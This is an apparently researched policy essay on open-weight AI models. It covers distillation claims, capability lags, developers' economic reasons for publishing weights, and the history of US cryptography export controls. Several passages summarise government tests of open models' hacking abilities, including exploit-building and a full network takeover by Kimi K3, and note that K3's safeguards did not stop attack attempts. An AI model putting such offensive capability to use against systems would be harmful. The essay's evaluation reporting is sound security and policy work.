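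Even if the companies extracted outputs, it may not have made much difference. On that question, Ho cites a figure of perhaps 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have obtained from Claude, 25 times what distilling R1 took. The compute figures also suggest that extraction may have helped. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, after training with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier, with about eleven times as much compute. Even if software progress reduced the compute needed tenfold a year, the reduction over that period would be only about threefold. Distillation could explain the remaining difference, but so could an error in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI marks as speculative.

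Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, thinks people have drawn the wrong conclusion from the allegations. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, he attributes Moonshot's July model to good execution on data, algorithms and architecture, and argues that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse at hacking than at other tasks. That would make sense if American companies' models refuse most requests for exploits, because a developer can copy only the answers it gets. Outsiders can't confirm how much distillation contributed because they can't see Moonshot's training data.

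### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the best models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on its index. The test is generous, because the open model has to come out ahead in only 5% of resampled comparisons. When Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. Its earlier calculation, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months, or 7 points.

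The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a wider gap. Its May evaluation, conducted shortly after the release of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, put the model about eight months behind the frontier. Looking at practical use, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in August in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that the newest open models could handle many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth.

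Hacking has had the closest scrutiny because it is the capability governments most fear in a released model. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimated that these models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In one of the institute's longer tests, on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

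The open models were also cheap to run. One long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish for Kimi K3, the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Dario Amodei had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. K3 appeared only ten weeks later, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out.

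A joint British and American assessment that July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was less favourable. It used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The second is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking into it takes 32 steps, which the testers estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours.

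| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | well above K3 |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Networks fully taken over | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The second row matters most: full control (arbitrary code execution) lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. In July, neither of the two leading open-weight models could achieve it on this test. K3's one complete takeover of the network is still worrying because it means a downloadable model can sometimes attack a small, badly defended company from start to finish once someone has given it a way in.

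The difference in the second row may not have lasted long. On 14 August Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. Zhipu then published them under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American frontier developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. CAISI's parent agency called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date.

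Epoch AI's own tests, reported in *Open-weight models*, put GLM-5.3 slightly further behind the closed frontier, at six to seven months on a cyber index. The same researchers also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes, which are published before the updated browser reaches users, into working attacks. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### What the benchmarks get wrong

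Some of these figures make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Epoch AI can also score only models with enough public results, so it misses the best models of closed laboratories when, as sometimes happens, they are kept unreleased. Moonshot chose its own benchmarks, so it could have picked ones that favoured its model.

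Other testing choices make the gap between open and closed models look larger. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. In the K3 assessment, the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The gap in what the models will actually do for someone with bad intentions is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

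An open-weight model can also improve after its release. In an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai stated that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Post-training costs far less than building a base model, and other people with the weights and enough skill can try it too. A test on release day therefore gives only a lower bound on the model's later capabilities.

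### What is left of the fourth premise

The premise that "nobody else reaches the same capability soon" is false if "soon" means within a year, since most of the measured lags fall between three and eight months. It is more accurate over shorter periods. In the spring and summer of 2026, only closed models had the most dangerous hacking abilities for several months. UK AISI regards such a gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix vulnerabilities before everybody has equivalent models.

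High training costs keep a capability scarce only until one developer that has it releases the weights. The worked example is misleading about how long scarcity lasts because it is based on when a small actor could train the capability for itself. Once any company with a few tens of millions of dollars for a training run catches up and publishes the weights, the actor with $10 million can download them, and so can an actor with no money for training.

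## Why would a company give away weights that cost so much to produce?

Rising costs might lead developers to stop publishing frontier weights on their own, so governments would not have to stop them. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has to earn the money back, and it can't charge much for something people can download for free. So far, some developers have stopped, while others are publishing larger models than ever.

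### What a developer gives up

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must either publish the weights now or keep them private for good. Publishing pays when

G > R + L

where G is the expected gain from publishing, R is the profit the developer loses when people run the model themselves or buy it from another host, and L is the value of the lead it loses when competitors build on the weights.

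The cost of training does not appear in the formula. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* calls it a sunk cost, meaning the developer has already spent the money and can't recover it through either choice. Cost matters before training, when the company and its investors decide whether to pay for the next model. Investors will want to see some revenue first, so a company that relies on outside money can't ignore R for long.

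For OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their best models, R and L are very large. A developer that is several months behind has less to lose. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works for OpenAI, made this point about Chinese companies in a July 2026 post that onusoz (2026) quoted in full. He thinks they publish weights partly out of ideology and partly because they know few people would pay for a Chinese model behind the frontier.

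### Companies that sell something else

A free model can help a company sell a complement, a product people use with it. When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of its complements. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* observes that the model is the product for only a few laboratories and a cost or a component for everyone else.

Nvidia is the clearest case. It sells the chips that models run on and publishes a family of open-weight models called Nemotron. Wing VC's *Kimi*, an investor's analysis, notes that an open model needs the same chips as a closed model of the same size, so cheaper models don't reduce chip sales. They mainly hurt companies that sell closed models. Wing VC puts the gross margin on a closed model at 80% of the price, compared with 40% to 45% for a company that hosts an open one. If customers spend $250 billion a year on inference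 by 2030, a 35-point difference is worth about $90 billion a year. That assumes all the work moves to open models and total spending stays the same, so the real figure would probably be smaller.

These incentives show in who signed the July letter defending open weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon, which rents out computing power. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026), cites the history of open-source software, which lowered costs and gave engineers a shared foundation. OpenAI signed later, though it has more to lose from free models than most of the other signatories.

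Alibaba has a cloud business to promote, and Webster (2026) suggests in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people who build on its Qwen models may send more business to Chinese cloud companies. Until recently, according to Interconnects, Alibaba published smaller Qwen models and sold its largest ones only through its own cloud. In July 2026 the company announced that it would release the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Lawfare warns developing countries that free Chinese weights tend to come with other components that cost far more.

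### Companies that need users, investors and chips

Moonshot has no large side business, and it kept its first Kimi model closed. The response was so poor that the company decided to publish the weights of later models, according to the blog Interconnected. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that its models were good and cheap for coding. Tunguz (2026), in *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative*, reports that the American coding company Cursor built its flagship model on Kimi's weights. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks that most Chinese laboratories turned to open release for similar practical reasons. In his view, they needed adoption and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley, and publishing was the way to get them.

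Attention also helps with hiring and fundraising. Webster argues that the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 showed other Chinese startups that an open release could help with both. After the success of Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot told investors it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the blogger thezvi. It is hard to tell how much of K3's success came from the open weights and how much from the model's quality, since the excitement began before anyone could download it.

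Publishing weights also lets a developer rely on other companies' chips to serve users. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, companies with spare chips could serve the users Moonshot had to turn away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the magazine that American chip controls don't fully explain why Chinese developers publish their weights, but do make publishing more attractive.

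State support is harder to document as a motive. Lambert knew of no senior Chinese leader who had publicly endorsed open-source AI before Xi Jinping did so in July 2026. By then, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had been publishing weights for a year or more. Webster traces the phrase Xi used to a 2017 government plan, but that plan predates modern language models. The government may well value the prestige and the foreign users, but the companies had their own reasons for releasing weights.

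### Meta's change of course

Meta helped make open-weight models popular when it released Llama in 2023. It earned its money from advertising and charged nobody for access to its models, so R was close to zero. Then it rebuilt its AI division at great expense and, in April 2026, launched a closed model, Muse Spark. At first Muse Spark served mainly Meta's own apps, with a private preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) considered this even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

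In July, Meta started selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, the first model it had charged businesses to use, according to Quartz (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the price was about a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged. Meta could now lose revenue by publishing its weights.

Meta nevertheless returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a computer with one graphics card. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg used the release to call for the US to lower barriers to open models so that domestic companies could compete with Chinese ones.

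Meta is again publishing the weights of strong models, but not those of its strongest. On October 12, *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced what Meta called its most capable models, which it offered only through its paid interface and its coding product. Three days later, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of weights for a version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token.

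Competition probably influenced the timing of Meta's release. According to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, the American startup Reflection and the French company Mistral had both announced new models, and Meta published a better one before either had released its weights. Meta claims that Muse Spark Open matches and sometimes beats leading Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Lambert more cautiously estimates that Meta's and Reflection's models roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models, and he points out that the Chinese models were already months old.

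### Delays, smaller models and licences

A developer can sell a model first and publish its weights later. Ball explained in a June 2026 essay, excerpted in Willison (2026), that laboratories earn most of their return in the first few months after a release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Waiting also reduces the gain from publishing, since an old model attracts less attention.

An invented example shows how the two effects interact. Suppose a closed model earns $90 million in its first month and half as much in each month after that. Publishing the weights ends those earnings but is worth $100 million at launch, and $15 million less for every month of delay. The developer should wait as long as the next month's earnings exceed the $15 million lost by waiting. The first three months meet that test, with earnings of $90 million, $45 million and $22.5 million, but the fourth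 would bring in only about $11 million. By publishing after three months, the developer gets a total of $212.5 million, compared with $100 million for publishing at once and $180 million for never publishing. If the model would earn only $10 million in its first month, the developer should publish immediately.

Actual delays loosely fit this pattern. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launch. Meta, which has far more users of its own, released the open version of Muse Spark about six months after the first one. Not every delay is about money, though. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking abilities.

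Another compromise is to publish a smaller model and sell the larger one. OpenAI does this with gpt-oss, and Google also has an open-weight family while keeping its most capable systems closed. Meta's equivalent is Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). These companies probably lose few sales to their small free models, because customers who need the best model still have to pay for it.

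Developers can also publish the full model but use the licence to charge the companies most likely to profit from it. Moonshot's terms became stricter between its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 and its licence for K3 (Willison, 2026). The K2 licence required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". The K3 licence keeps a similar rule. It also requires companies that sell access to language models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if their group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Companies that use K3 only internally need no such agreement.

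Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it, and expects Moonshot to get a share of the revenue. That would recover part of R while leaving most of G intact. Prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, are at least consistent with this. When the weights came out, seven companies offered K3 there, and Willison found that most of them charged the same as Moonshot. But the hosts also have their own costs. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* explains that free weights save a company the cost of research, but not the cost of computing each answer.

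Other developers have reason to copy Moonshot. BestHub links stricter licences to Chinese cloud companies that had started selling cheap coding subscriptions based on open models. It reports that MiniMax's licence for its M2.7 model allows free use for personal projects, non-profit organisations and academic research. Meta published Muse Spark Open under "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, though evidently not all, use it for free.

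These licences matter for government control as well as for revenue. An American company that downloads a file from a public website may have no dealings with the developer. If it has to sign a contract with Moonshot, the US government has a transaction it could forbid. Interconnected sums this up as "With revenue comes regulability." This would give the government control only over companies that want to resell the model openly, since someone planning a cyberattack has no reason to ask Moonshot for a contract.

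### Do free weights discourage investment in the frontier?

Ball also argued in the July post that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress. Companies pay for huge data centres because they expect to charge high prices for the best models. If a free model of nearly the same quality appears a few months later, they have to cut prices sooner. Lambert agrees with this part, and says that laboratories then have less profit to put into the next model and find it harder to raise money because investors value them less.

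Ball went further and predicted that if open weights came to dominate, the state would end up paying for AI as public infrastructure, which he called "full AI communism". As evidence, he recalled that when he worked in government, people lobbied him for a federally funded data centre, costing at least $10 billion, where startups could train models at a subsidy and then give them away.

Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, a think tank, replied in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). He argued that investment can continue after a product becomes a cheap commodity, because profits move elsewhere. The free operating system Linux does much of what Windows does, and companies built Android and much of the cloud industry on it. Open-source software also shows that a free good doesn't need a state to provide it. Stout also thought Ball's position was inconsistent. If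 customers will keep paying extra for frontier models, free substitutes pose little threat, and if they won't, the extra quality isn't worth the price.

That last argument does not account for timing. Customers may gladly pay extra for the best model but stop once a free one catches up. If that happens after four months instead of twelve, even a highly valued model may never earn back its cost. Linux is also an imperfect comparison, because many contributors could improve it gradually, whereas somebody has to pay for a frontier training run all at once. Ball's mechanism is therefore plausible, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026, when K3 came out, is nearly $10 billion, which shows no sign of a cutback. However, companies commit to such spending well in advance, so any effect would take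 longer to appear.

Lambert accepts that open models slow the leading laboratories somewhat, but he welcomes this because cheaper models spread through the economy faster and slower progress at the frontier leaves more time to deal with new dangers. He also doubts the slowdown is enough to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from ranking among the world's most valuable companies.

### Has cost closed the frontier?

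Among the companies that spend the most, the strongest models are closed. The Chinese developers that publish their best work spend much less.

| Developer | Recent open-weight models | Strongest model in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | none | closed |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | closed |
| Google | a separate open family | closed |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | closed (Muse Wonder) |
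| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 | open, after years of closed flagships |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | open, or promised (K3.1 Pro) |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | open after two weeks |

The money a company could earn by keeping a model closed explains OpenAI's and Alibaba's decisions about releasing weights better than training costs do. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private in 2020 and sold access instead, even though training such a model cost only a few million dollars. Alibaba moved toward releasing weights as its models grew.

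The published models were also fairly cheap to train by frontier standards. On the earlier assumptions, training Muse Spark Open on 50 trillion tokens would cost about $18 million before reinforcement learning, compared with $45 million for K3. Meta trained Muse Wonder, which it kept closed, at a gigawatt-scale data centre, and such a centre costs tens of billions of dollars to build. Nobody has published weights known to have cost a billion dollars to train, so the prediction that such costs would end open release is untested.

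At the training costs developers have paid so far, open weights have increasingly come from companies that are behind, short of chips, or selling something else. These reasons for releasing weights can weaken. If Moonshot catches up with the leaders and gets enough chips to serve its own customers, it will have more to lose by publishing its weights. After a stock market listing, it will also have to explain to shareholders why it gives its best product away.

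## What happened when the United States controlled the export of cryptography?

If companies keep finding reasons to publish model weights, a government that wants the weights kept private will have to intervene. The closest precedent is the control of encryption, which scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States restricted encryption exports from the start of the Cold War until 2000, and for the last decade of that period much of the encryption was software that anyone could copy.

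### Why encryption counted as a weapon

After the Second World War, governments were the main buyers of encryption equipment, so the State Department put all of it on the list of munitions. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that a software company therefore needed an individual licence to export encryption, which had to name the product and the final customer. Approval could take weeks or months, and a company that sold through resellers often didn't know who the final customer was. Whitfield Diffie, who helped invent modern cryptography, and Susan Landau both opposed the controls.

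The munitions law also took no account of foreign availability, that is, whether the buyer could get an equivalent product from another country. The Commerce Department had to consider this for goods with both civilian and military uses, but the State Department could refuse a licence even if the refusal would not stop the buyer from getting such a product.

The State Department took advice on encryption from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In the 1970s the NSA tried to restrict research as well as products. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The researchers gave the talk anyway, after Stanford consulted its lawyers. The NSA then hoped that a committee of the American Council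 on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee only suggested that authors submit their papers voluntarily.

Products were easier to control than ideas. No law stopped Americans from using strong encryption at home, but Diffie and Landau argue that export rules kept much of it out of American products. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building a second, stronger version for the domestic market cost money and showed foreign customers that theirs was weaker.

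### Why a 40-bit key is weak and a 128-bit key is not

An encryption key is a secret number, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to use a brute-force search, trying keys one by one until the message makes sense. On average, this takes half of the possible keys.

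In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on faster export approval for products that used either of two RSA ciphers with keys of at most 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could find such a key in about a month.

Four years later it was much easier. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) estimated how long attackers with different budgets would need to find a key. The 56-bit column is for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified information. The first entry in that column is scaled up from the paper's 40-bit figure.

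| Attacker's equipment | Average time for a 40-bit key | Average time for a 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| One $400 programmable chip card | 5 hours | 38 years |
| $10,000 of programmable chips | 12 minutes | 18 months |
| $300,000 of programmable chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 of custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million of custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members wanted to export stronger products, paid for the report, according to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996). Even so, the estimates hold up fairly well. Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, thinks the programmable-chip figures were optimistic, but correcting them would change the recommended key length by only a couple of bits.

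By 1998 there was a real machine to go by. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a computer that tested 88.8 billion DES keys per second and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key would take

2^40 / (8.88 × 10^10) ≈ 12 seconds

and trying every 128-bit key would take

2^128 / (8.88 × 10^10) ≈ 3.8 × 10^27 seconds

or about 1.2 × 10^20 years. A billion such machines working together would still need 120 billion years, nearly nine times the age of the universe. Faster chips don't help much either. If the computing power available for a given price doubled every 18 months, the 88 extra bits would take 132 years to overcome.

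Blaze and colleagues pointed out that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. Weak encryption therefore saved nobody any money, and companies sold it abroad because export rules left them little choice.

### The break of Netscape's export version

Netscape made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s and sold it in two versions. The American version used 128-bit keys. The export version did too, but it sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, so an attacker had to guess only the other 40.

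In July 1995 Hal Finney, a programmer, posted a recording of an encrypted session from the export version and challenged others to decrypt it. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, found the key in August. His announcement, *SSL challenge -- broken* (1995), describes an eight-day search of slightly more than half the possible keys, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. Another team had found the key about two hours earlier. Finney then set a second challenge, which about 200 volunteers solved over the internet in 32 hours.

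Netscape replied that Doligez had decrypted a single message, and that the cost was too high to be worthwhile for a credit-card thief. That was a fair description of his method, but a determined thief could do it for less. Blaze and colleagues calculated a few months later that someone who ran a $400 card for three years would pay about eight cents per key. In its reply, Netscape also asked its customers to help it lobby the US government to lift the controls.

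### PGP and the limits of prosecution

Companies like Netscape had offices, revenue and lawyers, so they generally obeyed the rules. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. PGP used public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key.

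When Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP, the Senate was considering a resolution that makers of secure communications equipment should build in a way for the government to read messages. *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (1996) explains that he released it before strong encryption could become illegal, and gave it away "to inoculate the body politic". He had worked entirely from published research, and he thought someone else would have written such a program if he hadn't.

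Zimmermann sent PGP to a couple of friends, who distributed it, and it was soon in use around the world. The US Customs Service investigated him for three years. In a court declaration on EFF's website, he says customs officers detained and questioned him at Dulles airport in November 1994 without the lawyer he had asked for. According to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), he maintained throughout the investigation that he had not put the program on the internet himself.

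In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (Zimmermann, 2021), Zimmermann wrote that he had always wanted PGP to spread worldwide, but couldn't admit this during the investigation because it would have helped a prosecutor prove intent. He also recalled a 2004 conversation with Robert Morris, a retired NSA official. Morris told him that the agency had worried less about the program than about its source code, the human-readable instructions, because the code would teach other people to write strong encryption.

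Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 and gave no reason. Diffie and Landau suspect that a book influenced the decision. MIT Press had published PGP's source code in 1995, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government had not tried to stop it. Officials claimed the power to control source code only in electronic form, so they were in the odd position of treating a program as a munition on a disk but not in a book.

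Zimmermann's new company deliberately used this gap. Hoffman (2020) recalls in *The History of Code is Free Speech* that he and the company's lawyers decided to print the entire source code of the next major version, again in a scannable typeface. Activists bought the 12 volumes, totalling 6,000 pages, in June 1997 and took them to Norway to scan, as The Irish Times reported in *Publish and be scanned*. About 80 volunteers then corrected the scanning errors and had a working program by mid-August, according to *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997), a post to a cryptography mailing list.

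The law delayed a legal copy of PGP abroad by about two months, but an illegal copy was available sooner. The Irish Times noted that the American version was on a server in the Netherlands before the Norwegian scanning was finished.

### Clipper and the offers that followed

The government also tried to make strong encryption acceptable by keeping the ability to decrypt it. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which had an 80-bit key and was meant to replace DES. The government would split a copy of each chip's key between two federal agencies, which could combine the halves when investigators had legal authority to listen.

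The American government adopted Clipper as an official standard in 1994, but hardly anyone bought it, probably in part because the government held the keys. Foreign banks had little reason to buy such a product, criminals had even less, and American customers could get encryption without that drawback.

In the summer of 1996, a National Research Council panel opposed the administration's policy in a study requested by Congress. Many opponents of the controls had expected the panel to back the government, since many of its 16 members were former officials and 13 had received security clearances. The panel concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. It recommended loosening the controls in stages, starting with easy export of DES, though it did not recommend abolishing them.

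Later that year the administration moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. Diffie and Landau call this more a change of form than of substance, because the licensing staff moved too. Companies could export DES fairly freely during 1997 and 1998, but only if they promised to develop products with "key recovery", a new name for Clipper's central idea of holding a spare key for the authorities.

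In September 1998 the government dropped that condition for keys of up to 56 bits. By then EFF's machine had broken a 56-bit key, and customers wanted 128-bit keys.

### The rules of January 2000

Members of Congress had been introducing bills to relax the controls since 1996, but never had enough votes to override a presidential veto. In 1999 one of these bills, the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act, passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. Before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the regulations itself. Diffie and Landau see this as a tactical surrender, since a regulation is easier to tighten again than a law.

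The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000, and key length largely stopped mattering. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still required a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption sold to foreign governments, military organisations and countries of concern. For "retail" products, which companies sold widely and did not customise, the review was supposed to take no more than 30 days. If the government had not replied by then, the company could ship.

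The rules were even lighter for source code that anyone could download. A programmer who posted it on a public website only had to notify the Commerce Department. This covered open-source software and code that people could read for free but had to license for commercial use, although granting a commercial licence to a foreign customer still needed approval. Diffie and Landau doubted that the notices were of much use, since intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway.

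### How much encryption did other countries make?

Opponents of the controls had argued for years that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey from George Washington University, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. That was 149 more than an earlier version of the survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of the products used ciphers stronger than DES.

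The researchers started from a database that they and others had kept since 1993. They posted requests for information on mailing lists, went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. They had also bought or downloaded some products over the years and judged them, on average, about as good as American ones.

Some of these companies did well because of the controls. The German company Brokat sold stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and took half of the European internet banking market. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a product that sat between a website and an American browser limited to 40-bit keys, and encrypted the traffic again with a 128-bit key. An American company could have built the same product but would have struggled to export it.

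Seventeen years later, when American and British officials were pressing for ways around encryption, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. They found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States, including 112 from Germany. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source.

They asked readers of Schneier's security blog and newsletter for suggestions, received about 600 entries, and found the rest in app stores, on GitHub and in Wikipedia's lists. They assigned each product to a country by its company's headquarters or its developers' contact address. Development of some products could move to other countries. For example, after the anonymous developers of the disk-encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it in 2014, programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania continued it under other names.

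Both surveys show that foreign supply existed, and both missed products, so the real numbers were higher. They are much weaker evidence about whether the controls worked, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without the controls, and a product with ten users counts as much as one with ten million. The 1999 survey therefore couldn't show, as Schneier and colleagues wrote that it had, that the restrictions "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world". Only about a fifth of the products in that survey were identified as using the stronger ciphers. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey.

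By contrast, a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets in 1996 and that customers often couldn't tell how strong a foreign product was. The agencies were defending their own policy, but they conceded that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving their security.

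### What the controls achieved

Diffie and Landau wanted the controls removed, but they write that the policy "succeeded for forty of those years". Even in the 1990s, the controls had more effect than the story of PGP suggests. Netscape had a browser with 128-bit encryption in April 1995, but most of its foreign customers had to wait almost five years before the rules allowed them to have it.

This delay was valuable to the NSA in large part because of how it collected intelligence. An interception system has to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. When few people encrypt, it can read most messages as they pass, and the encrypted ones stand out as worth keeping. The system can no longer sort messages that quickly if everybody encrypts, even with 40-bit keys, and it has to store far too many. A few thousand enthusiasts with PGP were therefore a much smaller problem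 for the NSA than a standard browser or email program that encrypted everything by default.

That required control over a few large companies, which the government largely had. Few open-source developers complied, according to Diffie and Landau, but large companies had too much to lose by refusing.

But the controls were not the only cause of the delay. Encryption was hard to build into communication systems, cost a lot up front, and was of little use until most other people had it too. In August 2000, months after the government relaxed the controls, Diffie and Landau wrote that only a minuscule share of the world's communications had any encryption.

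### Export-grade encryption comes back in 2015

The weak ciphers outlasted the rules that had required them. Netscape's protocol for secure web connections, SSL, included an "export-grade" option so that American and foreign software could connect. The engineers who wrote its successor, TLS, kept the option. In a mailing-list post, Price, an architect at the security company Network Associates, accepted this as settled: "SSL3 had export algorithms, so TLS1 does too, fine." But he urged his colleagues not to repeat it in new standards.

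The legal reason for the option disappeared in 2000, but many servers went on supporting it, often because nobody had thought to switch it off. In March 2015 researchers at INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA disclosed FREAK, an attack that exploited the option.

When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the server a list of the ciphers it can use. A FREAK attacker sat on the network between the two and changed the browser's request into one for export-grade encryption. A server that still supported it answered with a 512-bit public key. (Public keys have to be much longer than the keys discussed above, because there are shortcuts for breaking them.) Several popular browsers had a bug that made them accept this key even though they hadn't asked for it. The attacker could then work out the matching private key and read or alter the traffic.

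Breaking a 512-bit key means finding the two prime factors of a number it contains. In 1999 this took more than seven months, 292 computers and a Cray supercomputer, according to Clayton's records. By 2015 anyone could do it in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing. Many servers also kept the same export key for long periods, so an attacker who broke the key once could use it against many visitors. More than a third of the websites that browsers trusted for secure connections were vulnerable.

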